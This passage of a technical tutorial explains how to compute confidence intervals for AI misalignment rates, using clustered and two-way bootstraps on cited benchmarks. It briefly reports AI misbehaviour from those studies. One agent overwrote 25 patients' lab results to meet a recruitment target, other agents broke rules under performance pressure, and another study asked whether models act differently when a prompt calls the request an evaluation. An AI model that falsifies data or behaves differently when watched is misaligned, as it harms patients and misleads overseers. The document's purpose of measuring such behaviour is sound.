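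Uneven sampling usually makes the row average less precise for claims about new prompts, because a few prompts carry most of the weight. In Nadaf's reference model, each of the eight standard questions has 150/2,100 of the weight and each of the other 75 prompts has 12/2,100. The squared weights sum to 0.0433, as they would for about 23 equally weighted prompts (1/0.0433). If the true shares vary as much among the standard questions as among the rest, the standard error of the row average is nearly twice that of the cluster average, which weights all 83 prompts equally. Putting the cluster average's interval around the row average would then make the row average look much more precise than it is.

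### Fixed or sampled prompts

Both formulas depend on Miller's assumption that the prompts are random draws from an infinite population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls that population a "question universe" and argues that evaluators should care about the average over it rather than the average on the test.

One objection is that the prompts were not sampled from a larger population. A benchmark is a published list, and every laboratory runs the same one. On this view, repeating the evaluation would produce new responses to the same prompts, so the only uncertainty comes from sampling the responses. The variance is then $\sigma^2/(Cm)$, which gives a standard error of 0.44 points in the example with 100 prompts and 50 samples each. The naive standard error of 0.57 points is slightly too large for a claim about these prompts and far too small for a claim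 about other prompts.

Wang accepts the fixed view when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions. Most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, and for these the fixed view can mislead. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The second model is certainly better on that list. But chance in the choice of questions typically moves such a score by five points, so the result is very weak evidence about which model would do better on a new list.

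Psychologists debated the same problem half a century earlier. In a typical language experiment, many participants respond to the same set of words, and researchers used to treat the participants as a random sample and the words as fixed. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark objected that words differ from one another just as people do, so a result might hold only for the words in the experiment. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) credit Clark with changing standard practice, so that researchers began to test whether an effect generalised across words as well as people.

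Forster and Dickinson supported Clark's argument with simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Tests that allowed for only one source of variation produced, in extreme cases, at least ten times as many false positives as intended. However, Clark's proposed correction was too cautious when the words differed little. A misalignment evaluation with eight prompts and thousands of responses resembles the experiments Clark criticised, with model samples in place of participants.

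*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for deciding between the two views. For a survey or test, clustering is justified if the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample. The data alone cannot determine whether to cluster. In one of the paper's simulations, the clustered standard error of a treatment effect was 25 times the ordinary one, yet the ordinary one was correct. This was because the sample included people from all 100 clusters in the population and the simulation assigned the treatment to individuals at random. A large gap between the two errors therefore shows that the choice matters, but not which error is correct.

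Many evaluations fall between the extremes. If the evaluator draws $C$ prompts at random from a finite list of $N$, the standard correction for finite populations gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{rate}) = \left(1-\frac{C}{N}\right)\frac{\tau^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Cm}$$

In the fixed view, $N = C$, and in Miller's, $N$ is infinite. Mustahsan and colleagues, for example, tested a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, so they sampled from a real population and the correction is only 6%.

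The same rule helps to choose the level of clustering. Mandujano Reyes drew 1,497 questions from a benchmark, making sure to include all 14 of its subjects, then treated the subjects as randomly drawn. That makes sense for predicting performance on new subjects. For measuring performance on those 14 alone, the standard error does not need to account for sampling subjects, because all of them are included. Anthropic recommends clustering on whatever the evaluator drew at random, such as the passage in a reading test. In a misalignment test with paraphrases, that is usually the underlying question, so all its wordings go in one cluster.

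Treating the wordings themselves as random draws requires a further assumption. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) specifies that the variants must measure the same thing and keep the task, content and answer format constant. A version of a question with an added instruction to answer in JSON would not count as another wording of the original.

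### Official guidance and the claims each view supports

In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguished benchmark accuracy (on the fixed list of questions) from generalised accuracy (on the wider population), and tested 22 models on three benchmarks. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, this error is valid for generalised accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population.

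Keller and colleagues favour a generalised linear mixed model, a hierarchical model suited to right-or-wrong outcomes. It gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation within them. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about formal logic. On the penguin task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from one another. Extra samples per question would therefore improve precision more on the logic task. An evaluator using such a model to estimate a misalignment rate from unequal row counts would also have to check which average it estimates.

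In the example with 100 prompts, 50 samples each and a rate of 20%, the standard error depends on the claim as follows:

| Claim about the model | What a repeat would redraw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| It gives misaligned answers 20% of the time on these 100 prompts | Responses | 0.4 points |
| It does so on a list of 400 prompts from which these were a random draw | Responses and prompts, from the list | 2.2 points |
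| It does so on prompts of this kind in general | Responses and prompts, without limit | 2.6 points |

The first line is enough to check whether a new version of a model is worse on a standard test, or to show that a fine-tuned model misbehaves on prompts where the original did not. Calling a model broadly misaligned, or predicting its behaviour on untested prompts, requires the last line.

Even the widest of these intervals is valid only if the evaluator chose the prompts without regard to the answers. Betley and colleagues took the answers into account when choosing their eight questions, and no standard error corrects for this.

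## An agent benchmark with forty scenarios

The cluster bootstrap is an alternative to the clustered standard error that needs no variance formula. It resamples whole prompts many times and records how much the misalignment rate varies. An AI agent benchmark with only 40 scenarios shows how the method works and where it becomes unreliable.

### Forty scenarios in two variants

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. Each scenario gives the agent a role, a multi-step task, and a simulated computer with files and tools. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory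 results of the other 25 so that these patients would pass the screening.

Every scenario has two variants. The mandated variant orders the agent to reach the target, while the incentivized variant only mentions what depends on reaching it. Each model attempts each variant once at temperature zero, for 80 runs per model. Four judge models score every run from 0 to 5, and a run counts as misaligned if the median score is at least 3. The median excludes a judge's score of its own run. Three of the 12 models are missing some runs because of technical errors. Each scenario is therefore a prompt cluster with at most two rows per model.

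The models date from 2025 and 2026, and newer releases have since overtaken them. Seven of the 12 show the range of results:

| Model | Valid runs | Row average | 95% interval for the row average | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74 | 16.2% | 7.8% to 26.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 21.2% | 10.0% to 33.8% | 21.2% |
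| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78 | 35.9% | 22.4% to 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 43.8% | 30.0% to 57.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80 | 43.8% | 30.0% to 57.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 78 | 62.8% | 48.7% to 76.2% | 62.8% |

Li and colleagues report the row average. The cluster average can be calculated from their count of how often the two variants of a scenario gave the same result. For MiniMax, both runs were misaligned in 11 scenarios, one of the two in 6, and neither in 21. The other two scenarios have one valid run each, both aligned. The row average is (22 + 6)/78, or 35.9%, and the cluster average is (11 + 3)/40, or 35.0%. They differ because the two scenarios with one valid run have full weight in the cluster average but only half the usual weight in the row average. Grok has no valid runs for one scenario and two for each of the other 39, so its two averages are equal.

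With so few lost runs, the choice of weights hardly matters. The intervals are wide because behaviour differs so much between scenarios. For example, two scenarios involve nearly the same statistical check on experimental data, but across all 12 models, agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

The intervals are calculated as if the 40 scenarios were a random sample from a wider population of similar stress tests. Li and colleagues warn that these tests do not represent everyday use, so the rates do not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. Nineteen of the scenarios are about healthcare, so weighting scenarios equally gives that field nearly half the weight. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the judges' verdicts, which is reasonable here because in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed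 on whether the run was misaligned.

### The cluster bootstrap step by step

The evaluator first chooses the headline rate and sorts the rows into $C$ clusters. The procedure is then:

1. Draw $C$ clusters at random with replacement. Some come up several times, and a little over a third do not come up at all.
2. Keep every row of each cluster drawn. A cluster that comes up twice contributes all its rows twice.
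3. Recompute the headline rate on these rows, using the same estimator.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times. Li and colleagues use 10,000 replicates.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Let $w_c$ be the number of times cluster $c$ comes up in a replicate. The two averages become

$$\text{row average} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,m_c\,p_c}{\sum_c w_c\,m_c}, \qquad \text{cluster average} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

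The row average is a ratio of totals whose denominator changes between replicates when clusters differ in size, while the cluster average is a mean of shares whose denominator stays at $C$. If the headline rate excludes clusters with no valid rows, as it must for Grok's lost scenario, the evaluator should exclude them before drawing replicates.

One replicate for MiniMax is short enough to work out by hand. Scenarios with the same result are interchangeable, so only the number of each kind matters. Suppose the 40 draws come out as follows:

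| Result in the scenario | Scenarios in the data | Times drawn | Rows | Misaligned rows | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs misaligned | 11 | 13 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| One of two misaligned | 6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Neither misaligned | 21 | 19 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| One valid run, aligned | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 77 | 31 | 15.5 |

The row average in this replicate is 31/77, or 40.3%, and the cluster average is 15.5/40, or 38.8%. Both are above the headline rates because this draw happened to include more bad scenarios than the original data. Over many replicates, the row average gives the published interval of 22.4% to 49.4%. The cluster average has a bootstrap standard error of 6.9 points, so its interval runs from about 21.5% to 48.5%.

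The evaluator shouldn't also redraw the runs inside each scenario. The observed shares already vary partly because of chance in individual runs, and a second redraw would count that noise twice.

### Why redrawing rows is not enough

A simpler bootstrap would redraw MiniMax's 78 runs one at a time. It would give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.359 \times 0.641}{78}} = 0.054$$

and an interval of about 25% to 47%. The published interval is 27% wider. The two variants of a scenario share the same files, tools and loopholes, and MiniMax behaved the same way in both variants of 32 of its 38 complete scenarios. Redrawing single runs splits these pairs up. Good and bad scenarios then balance out within each replicate more evenly than they would in a fresh set of 40 scenarios, so the rate moves too little.

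The error is smaller for Llama 4 Maverick, which behaved differently between the two variants in 8 scenarios and misbehaved in both variants in only 2. Its published interval is about 8% wider than the interval obtained by redrawing single runs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, ran both kinds of bootstrap on the same data. In their benchmark, four models each propose an experiment based on a group of four research papers, and a judge compares the proposals two at a time. The 200 groups yield six comparisons each, or 1,200 in total. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into an ability score for each of the four. Redrawing whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the score's interval by 11% for GPT-5.2, 20% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for GLM-5 (from 0.245 to 0.311).

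The four models kept the same order in all 10,000 replicates under both methods, because the gaps between most of them were far larger than the intervals. Comparisons within a group share the same papers and the same four proposals, so the mechanism is the same as for misalignment rates, although these scores measure something else. With larger clusters, the error can be much larger than 27%. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 50 samples each and an intracluster correlation of 0.4, redrawing whole prompts would make the interval about 4.5 times as wide as redrawing rows.

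The evaluator also has to find all the links between rows. *MisleadQA* computes its main intervals by resampling 489 sources, but some sources share documents or wrong answer options. Merging these leaves 132 groups. False context misled models 46.1 percentage points more often than true context about a different entity, time or place did. Resampling groups instead of sources widened the interval for that difference more than threefold, from 41.9–50.0 to 30.0–57.1.

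One of the 132 groups contains 400 of the 959 items, all about minimum wages in US states. This group has 42% of the weight when items count equally, so the sample is no more informative than about six equal groups ($1/0.417^2 = 5.7$). The group is also absent from 37% of replicates. A reader therefore needs to know the sizes of the largest groups as well as the total number of groups.

### Paired comparisons between models

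Grok's interval (48.7% to 76.2%) overlaps that of Qwen3.6-27B (30.0% to 57.5%), which might suggest that the benchmark cannot tell them apart. But both models faced the same scenarios. Li and colleagues therefore draw one set of scenarios per replicate, compute both models' rates on it and record the difference:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 minus Qwen3.6-27B | +19.1 points | 5.2 to 32.9 |
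| Grok 4.20 minus Gemini 3.1 Pro | +19.1 | 3.7 to 34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro minus Qwen3.6-27B | 0.0 | −16.2 to 16.2 |
| Grok 4.20 minus Grok 4.1 | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 minus GPT-5.1 | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro minus Gemini 3.0 Pro | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 |

If Grok and Qwen had faced separate sets of scenarios, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{7.0^2 + 6.9^2}$, or 9.8 points, and the interval would run from about 0 to 38. The paired interval implies a standard error of 7.1 points, because pairing cancels the variation that the two models share.

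Gemini and Qwen have identical rates, but forty scenarios are too few to show that the two models are equally safe, because the interval for the difference extends 16 points in either direction.

Li and colleagues chose the comparisons between different companies' models after seeing the results, and did not correct for the 66 possible pairs among the 12 models. They also compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate was lower for five of the newer models and higher for four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT had intervals that excluded zero. Grok's increase was 3.8 times the standard error implied by its interval, and GPT's was 2.7 times. Multiplying the p-values by nine, a standard correction for nine comparisons, leaves strong evidence that Grok's rate rose. GPT's corrected p-value is about 0.055, so the evidence that its rate rose is weaker than its interval suggests.

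### When clusters are few

The bootstrap treats the observed clusters as if they were the population, which is a poor approximation when there are only a handful. The interval is too narrow even when the shares follow a normal distribution. With $C$ clusters, the bootstrap standard error is slightly too small, by a factor of $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$, and the percentiles do not account for uncertainty about the spread between clusters. Compared with a Student's t interval, which corrects for both problems, the bootstrap interval is about 22% too narrow with 8 clusters, 9% with 20, 4% with 40 and 2% with 83.

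The interval is even less reliable when misaligned answers are concentrated in a few prompts, as they often are. Suppose a model always gives misaligned answers to one prompt in five and never to the others, so the true rate is 20%. With eight prompts, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 82% of the time. Nearly all the failures occur when none of the eight prompts produces misaligned answers, which happens 17% of the time ($0.8^8$) and gives an interval of zero width.

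Burnat and Davidson (2026) faced a related problem with 20 items in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the request as part of an internal safety evaluation. Each item had two wordings and three framings (evaluation, live use or neutral), and each model answered every combination seven times. One analysis compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It used 1,680 answers in 20 clusters, one per item.

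A logistic regression with clustered standard errors suggested that post-training changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful compliance (p = 0.025). A studentised cluster bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.18. This method divides each replicate's distance from the original estimate by the replicate's own standard error, and the p-value is the share of replicates in which this ratio is at least as large as the original test statistic, 2.25. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods gave similar p-values (0.050 from the regression and 0.062 from the bootstrap).

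The post-trained model gave 48 harmful answers in 840, and 29 of them were to the same item. A bootstrap redraw of the 20 items leaves that item out 36% of the time. Burnat and Davidson found that the standard errors became unstable in replicates with almost no harmful answers. They attribute the higher p-value to this known weakness of the bootstrap and keep 0.025 as the main result for harmful compliance. They note that 99.5% of the replicates agreed on the direction of the effect.

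That agreement is reasonable evidence about the direction of the effect. The p-value of 0.025 is still unreliable, because the formula also assumes many clusters, and one item supplied most of the post-trained model's harmful answers. The methods disagree, so it is unclear whether the effect is statistically significant.

Simulation can show how often such intervals fail, because the researcher sets the true rate. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage, the share of simulated data sets in which an interval contains the true value. For 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. They also simulated clustered questions, using 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of about five questions each. With little data, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Of all the methods they compared, including the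 bootstrap, only a Bayesian model that allows for clusters had the right coverage at every size.

In the notation used for prompts, with $Y_c$ the number of misaligned rows in cluster $c$, the model is

$$p_c \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad Y_c \sim \text{Binomial}(m_c,\; p_c)$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall rate, and $d$ controls how similar the prompts are. The intracluster correlation is $1/(1+d)$, so a small $d$ means that prompts differ greatly. The prior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior for $d$ is exponential with mean 1. The analyst draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from these priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given those values. The analyst then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes percentiles of $\theta$ to get the interval.

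The simulation favours this method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the clustered data from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. In further tests where the true rates came from other distributions, they report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the standard formulas. That result is more modest and closer to what an evaluator could expect with real prompts.

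The parameter $\theta$ is the mean of the prompts' true shares, so it corresponds to the cluster average. Like other hierarchical models, this one gives more weight to prompts with more rows, so the estimate can be biased if row counts are related to misalignment. The method works better for a benchmark like the one with 40 scenarios, where nearly all clusters have two rows, than for a set with 12 rows for some prompts and 150 for others.

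### Undefined replicates

Some replicates have no defined rate. Suppose a filter removes unusable answers and only two of eight prompts have any left. A redraw misses both one time in ten, since $(6/8)^8 = 0.10$, and the rate is then 0/0.

The analysis rules in *MisleadQA* treat such a rate as undefined rather than zero, because counting it as zero would add clean results that nobody observed. The benchmark's headline figures are means over six models. If one model's rate is undefined in a replicate, the mean for that replicate is undefined too, because averaging over the remaining models would change the estimator from one replicate to the next. The analysis excludes undefined replicates only from the interval for the affected statistic. All 10,000 replicates were valid for both main comparisons.

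Burnat and Davidson dropped 26 of their 1,000 replicates for harmful compliance because the regression failed when a redraw contained too few harmful answers. Leaving out a few replicates rarely matters, but these were not a random selection, and they make up 2.6% of the total, slightly more than the 2.5% that lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. If all the missing results belonged at one end, the remaining replicates would not determine that end of the interval. The p-value is less sensitive, since counting all 26 as extreme would raise it only from 0.18 to about 0.20.

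### When no row is misaligned

Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs, so every redraw of its scenarios also has none and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The true rate could still be above zero. If one scenario in 20 could lead the model to misaligned behavior, a random set of 40 would contain no such scenario 13% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore add a Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The bound $u$ is the rate at which 40 clean scenarios in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

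$$(1-u)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad u = 1 - 0.025^{1/40} = 8.8\%$$

The 8.8% upper bound applies to the chance that a new scenario would produce a misaligned run in at least one of its two variants. The misalignment rate per run cannot be higher than that chance, so 8.8% is also a safe upper bound for the rate. Treating the 80 runs as independent would give a bound of 4.5%, which is correct only if the two variants of a scenario are unrelated.

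The problem also affects comparisons. The published difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Claude is 16.2 points, with an interval of 7.8 to 26.0. These match Llama's own rate and interval because Claude's rate is zero in every replicate. The difference in safety is still well supported. Llama misbehaved in 10 scenarios where Claude did not, and the reverse never happened. If each of those 10 had been equally likely to go against either model, a result this one-sided would occur about twice in a thousand times.

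The number of independent units matters even more when each prompt has many rows. Nadaf's reference evaluation has 2,100 rows from 83 prompts. Suppose another model went through the same evaluation without giving a single misaligned answer. The same calculation then gives different upper bounds for different quantities:

| Quantity | Clean units in the calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Row average on these 83 prompts, with new answers | 2,100 rows | 0.18% |
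| Cluster average on these 83 prompts, with new answers | 900 rows | 0.37% |
| Cluster average on new prompts of the same kind | 83 prompts | 4.3% |

The bound of 0.18% is $1 - 0.025^{1/2100}$. It holds for the row average even if the misaligned share differs between prompts, as long as the answers to each prompt are independent draws. The cluster average could be higher. In the worst case, all the misalignment is in the 75 prompts with 12 rows each. The 900 clean rows from those prompts limit their average misaligned share to 0.41%, and multiplying by 75/83 gives a bound of 0.37% for the cluster average.

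For new prompts, the bound is $1 - 0.025^{1/83}$, or 4.3%. This is an upper bound on the share of prompts that would produce at least one misaligned answer under this sampling plan, and the cluster average cannot exceed that share. The bound is higher than necessary if every prompt has the same low rate of misaligned answers, because 2,100 clean rows would then be strong evidence about new prompts. It is about right if a few prompts nearly always produce misaligned answers. Suppose 2% of prompts do so and the rest never do. An evaluator would still get 2,100 clean rows 19% of the time ($0.98^{83}$), although the true rate is 11 times the bound calculated from rows.

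In Nadaf's injection experiment, the random vector produced no misaligned answers in 700 responses at each of the five main doses. At any one dose, the upper bound is 0.5% for the row average on the prompts tested and 4.3% for new prompts. More answers to the same prompts would lower only the first figure. To bring the bound for new prompts below 1%, an evaluator would need 368 prompts with no misaligned answers.

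## When questions, content draws and training runs all vary

A one-way cluster bootstrap resamples a single kind of unit, such as prompts. Its confidence interval is too narrow if responses are also linked in another way, such as by sharing the same examples in the prompt or coming from the same fine-tuning run.

### The same harmful text, presented in two ways

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a form of emergent misalignment that needs no fine-tuning. A model reads a few pieces of bad advice in its prompt and then gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They ask whether reading the harmful text is enough to cause this, or whether the prompt must also present it as behaviour to continue.

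Each prompt contained eight harmful answers. In the demonstration condition, each answer followed the user question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the model's next answer. In the document condition, the same answers appeared as excerpts to consult. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered one of 64 test questions. For each of two subjects, risky finance and extreme sports, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers, called content draws. They collected one response per condition for every combination of question and content draw, which gave 640 responses per condition for each subject. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses using Nadaf's cut-offs.

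| Subject | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points | 19.8 to 41.1 |
| Sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points | 22.0 to 41.6 |

In a separate finance test, adding an instruction to continue the documents' style raised the misalignment rate with harmful documents from 0% to 68.0%. A similar instruction with harmless documents produced no misaligned answers, so both the harmful text and the instruction mattered. The effect depends on the model, since smaller tests showed no gap for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The intervals in the table apply only to Gemini.

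Liu and colleagues average each question's responses within a condition before calculating an interval. This doesn't affect the main experiment, which has one response per combination. In the finance test with the added instruction, it reduced 128 responses per condition to 64 values, so the rate is a cluster average.

Incoherent responses stay in the denominator and count as not misaligned, because the filter can remove more responses in one condition than in the other. In the sports experiment, the misalignment rate among coherent responses was 33.8% for demonstrations and 1.0% for documents. Together with the rates in the table, these figures imply that the filter flagged about 28 of 640 responses in the demonstrations condition and at least 114 of 640 in the documents condition. Dropping those responses would have meant comparing the conditions on different mixes of questions. The choice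 made little difference here because documents produced so few misaligned answers. Without the incoherent responses, the gap would have been 32.8 points instead of 31.6.

### Redrawing questions and content draws together

Every response belongs to two clusters, its question and its content draw. Some draws contain examples that provoke more misalignment than others, and these draws raise the rate on many questions at once. The gap ranged from 11 to 41 points across the ten finance draws and from 20 to 44 across the sports draws. A bootstrap over questions would keep the same ten draws in every replicate and miss this variation.

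Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average over data with two crossing kinds of cluster. For a full grid of $C$ questions and $D$ content draws, it simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\tau_q^2}{C} + \frac{\tau_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{CD}$$

where $\tau_q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\tau_d^2$ the variance between content draws, and $\sigma^2$ the variance left within single combinations. Adding questions does nothing to reduce the middle term.

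The two-way bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without fitting a model:

1. Pick 64 questions at random with replacement.
2. Separately, pick ten content draws at random with replacement.
3. Build a new grid from every pairing of the picked questions and draws, keeping the demonstration and document responses of each combination together.
4. Recompute the gap.
5. Repeat 20,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

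The third step multiplies the counts. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that, in experiments with participants and words, if a participant is picked twice and a word three times, the rows they share are included six times.

The four invented prompts D to G, with three responses each, can serve as a small grid. Suppose the responses came from content draws X, Y and Z, and that documents never produced a misaligned answer, so each 1 is a difference between the conditions:

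| Question | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 6/12, or 50 points. Suppose a replicate picks questions D, D, F and G and draws X, Z and Z. The response to D under X counts twice and the one under Z four times, while the response to F under X counts once. That makes 7 out of 12, or 58 points. Over all possible replicates, the standard error depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

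| Redrawn | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Content draws only | 11.8 points |
| Single responses | 14.4 points |
| Questions only | 18.6 points |
| Questions and content draws | 23.3 points |

In the real finance experiment, treating the 640 paired differences as independent would give a standard error of about 1.8 points and an interval from 26 to 34. The published interval is three times as wide, which implies a standard error of 5.4 points. The ten finance draws span 30 points. Ten values with that range typically have a standard deviation of about 10 points, which would give a standard error of about 3 points from the draws alone. The questions therefore probably contribute more uncertainty than the draws.

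Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap is exact for such data, and shows that this one slightly overstates the variance, partly because it counts $\sigma^2$ about three times. With only ten draws, however, the bootstrap also understates the draws' share of the variance by 10%.

### The sign-flip test

Liu and colleagues also test whether the gap could be due to chance in the content draws. They average the paired differences over the 64 questions within each draw, which leaves ten gaps. If the presentation made no difference, each gap would be as likely to be negative as positive. They therefore compute the mean under all $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways of assigning the signs and count how many means are at least as far from zero as the real one. All ten gaps were positive for both subjects, so only the original signs and their exact reversal give a mean that far from zero, and the p-value is 2/1,024,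 or about 0.002.

This is the lowest p-value that ten draws can give, and it would be the same if every gap were one point. In the small grid, the gaps for X, Y and Z are 75, 50 and 25 points, yet the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The test holds the questions fixed, so it supports a claim about new examples of bad advice on these 64 questions. A claim that also covers other questions needs the two-way interval.

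A later experiment had only three content draws and 35 new questions in seven groups. It placed the harmful answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and measured how much an instruction to continue raised the misalignment rate. For xAI's Grok 4.1, the increase on the finance material was 34.3 points larger (interval 14.3 to 61.0) when the harmful answers were in the model's own turns. A sign-flip test over the seven groups gave a p-value of 0.031, or 0.094 after correction for three tests. With so few content draws and question groups, an interval far from zero is not strong evidence by itself.

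### Sixteen families instead of 35 questions

Some of the 64 questions are near-duplicates, such as an original and a reformatted version. Liu and colleagues first removed every question close to subjects such as money, physical danger or health, which left 35. They then sorted these into 16 semantic families from the text of the questions alone, averaged within each family and redrew families instead of questions:

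| Subject | Gap over 35 questions | Gap over 16 families |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 27.4 points (14.9 to 41.4) | 27.9 points (13.1 to 45.4) |
| Sports | 30.0 points (17.7 to 43.1) | 27.0 points (15.3 to 39.4) |

Grouping questions into families cut the number of units on the question side by more than half, while the ten content draws stayed the same. The finance interval became 22% wider, as one would expect with fewer units, but the sports interval became 5% narrower. The grouping also changed the weights, because large families no longer count for more than small ones. Redrawing families while keeping equal weight per question would isolate the effect of changing the unit.

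The change in weights also explains the lower sports gap. By the covariance identity, a fall of 3.0 points with a mean family size of 2.2 questions means that larger families tended to have larger gaps. The published table of family results is confusing because its rates weight questions equally but its gap weights families equally. For sports, it lists rates of 31.4% and 1.4%, which differ by 30.0 points, next to a gap of 27.0.

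### Fine-tuning runs as clusters

Responses from the same fine-tuning run are correlated, just as responses that share a content draw are. The random seed sets details such as the order of the training examples, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. A bootstrap over prompts holds the trained model fixed, so it can show how the rate would change on other prompts but not after a new fine-tune.

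In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, with different seeds. A measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies, although their accuracy hardly varied. They then used a two-way bootstrap over training runs and test items to compare two ways of reducing the bias. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the items and 0.132 when they resampled both. Ignoring the variation in either runs or items would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

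In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues fine-tune three models per setting and show error bars over the three runs. Their published code resamples the values it receives with replacement. If those values are three run averages, a resample consists entirely of the lowest average 1 time in 27, or 3.7%, and likewise for the highest. This is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95% interval" runs from the lowest average to the highest. If run averages are distributed symmetrically around their long-run mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains that mean only 75% of the time.

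Nadaf takes a different approach in an experiment on combining domains of bad data. One model was fine-tuned on four domains together, and another was made by adding up the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes. The outcome is how much the log-probability of misaligned answers rose, in natural-log units (nats). The jointly trained model's rise was 12.6 nats larger, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. The interval combines two sources of variance:

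$$\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{seeds}}^2$$

The prompt part comes from a bootstrap over 52 prompt clusters. The four separate fine-tunes had one run each, so Nadaf estimated the seed part from other fine-tunes that had several runs, where the pooled standard deviation was 0.21 nats. Even if the errors of all four runs carried over in full, they would contribute only 0.42 nats ($0.21 \times \sqrt{4}$), against a total standard error of 1.7, and widen the interval by about 3%.

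Training runs could still matter for misalignment rates. Nadaf's measure involves no sampled answers and no threshold, so a judged rate could vary much more between runs. Using the borrowed figure also means assuming that all the fine-tunes are equally sensitive to the seed. The interval doesn't cover the choice of measure either. When Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers, the difference became −9.2 nats, with an interval of −12.9 to −5.4.

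The intervals support different claims:

| Result | What the interval allows to vary | What it holds fixed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf's reference rate, 27.7% | 83 prompts | Three trained models | These models on similar prompts |
| Tan and colleagues' error bars | Three training runs | Eight questions | New fine-tunes on the same eight questions |
| Nadaf's difference of 12.6 nats | 52 prompts and the training seed | Training data and measure | New fine-tunes on similar prompts |
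| Liu and colleagues' finance gap, 30.0 points | 64 questions and ten content draws | The Gemini model | Gemini with similar questions and examples |

### How little three runs can show

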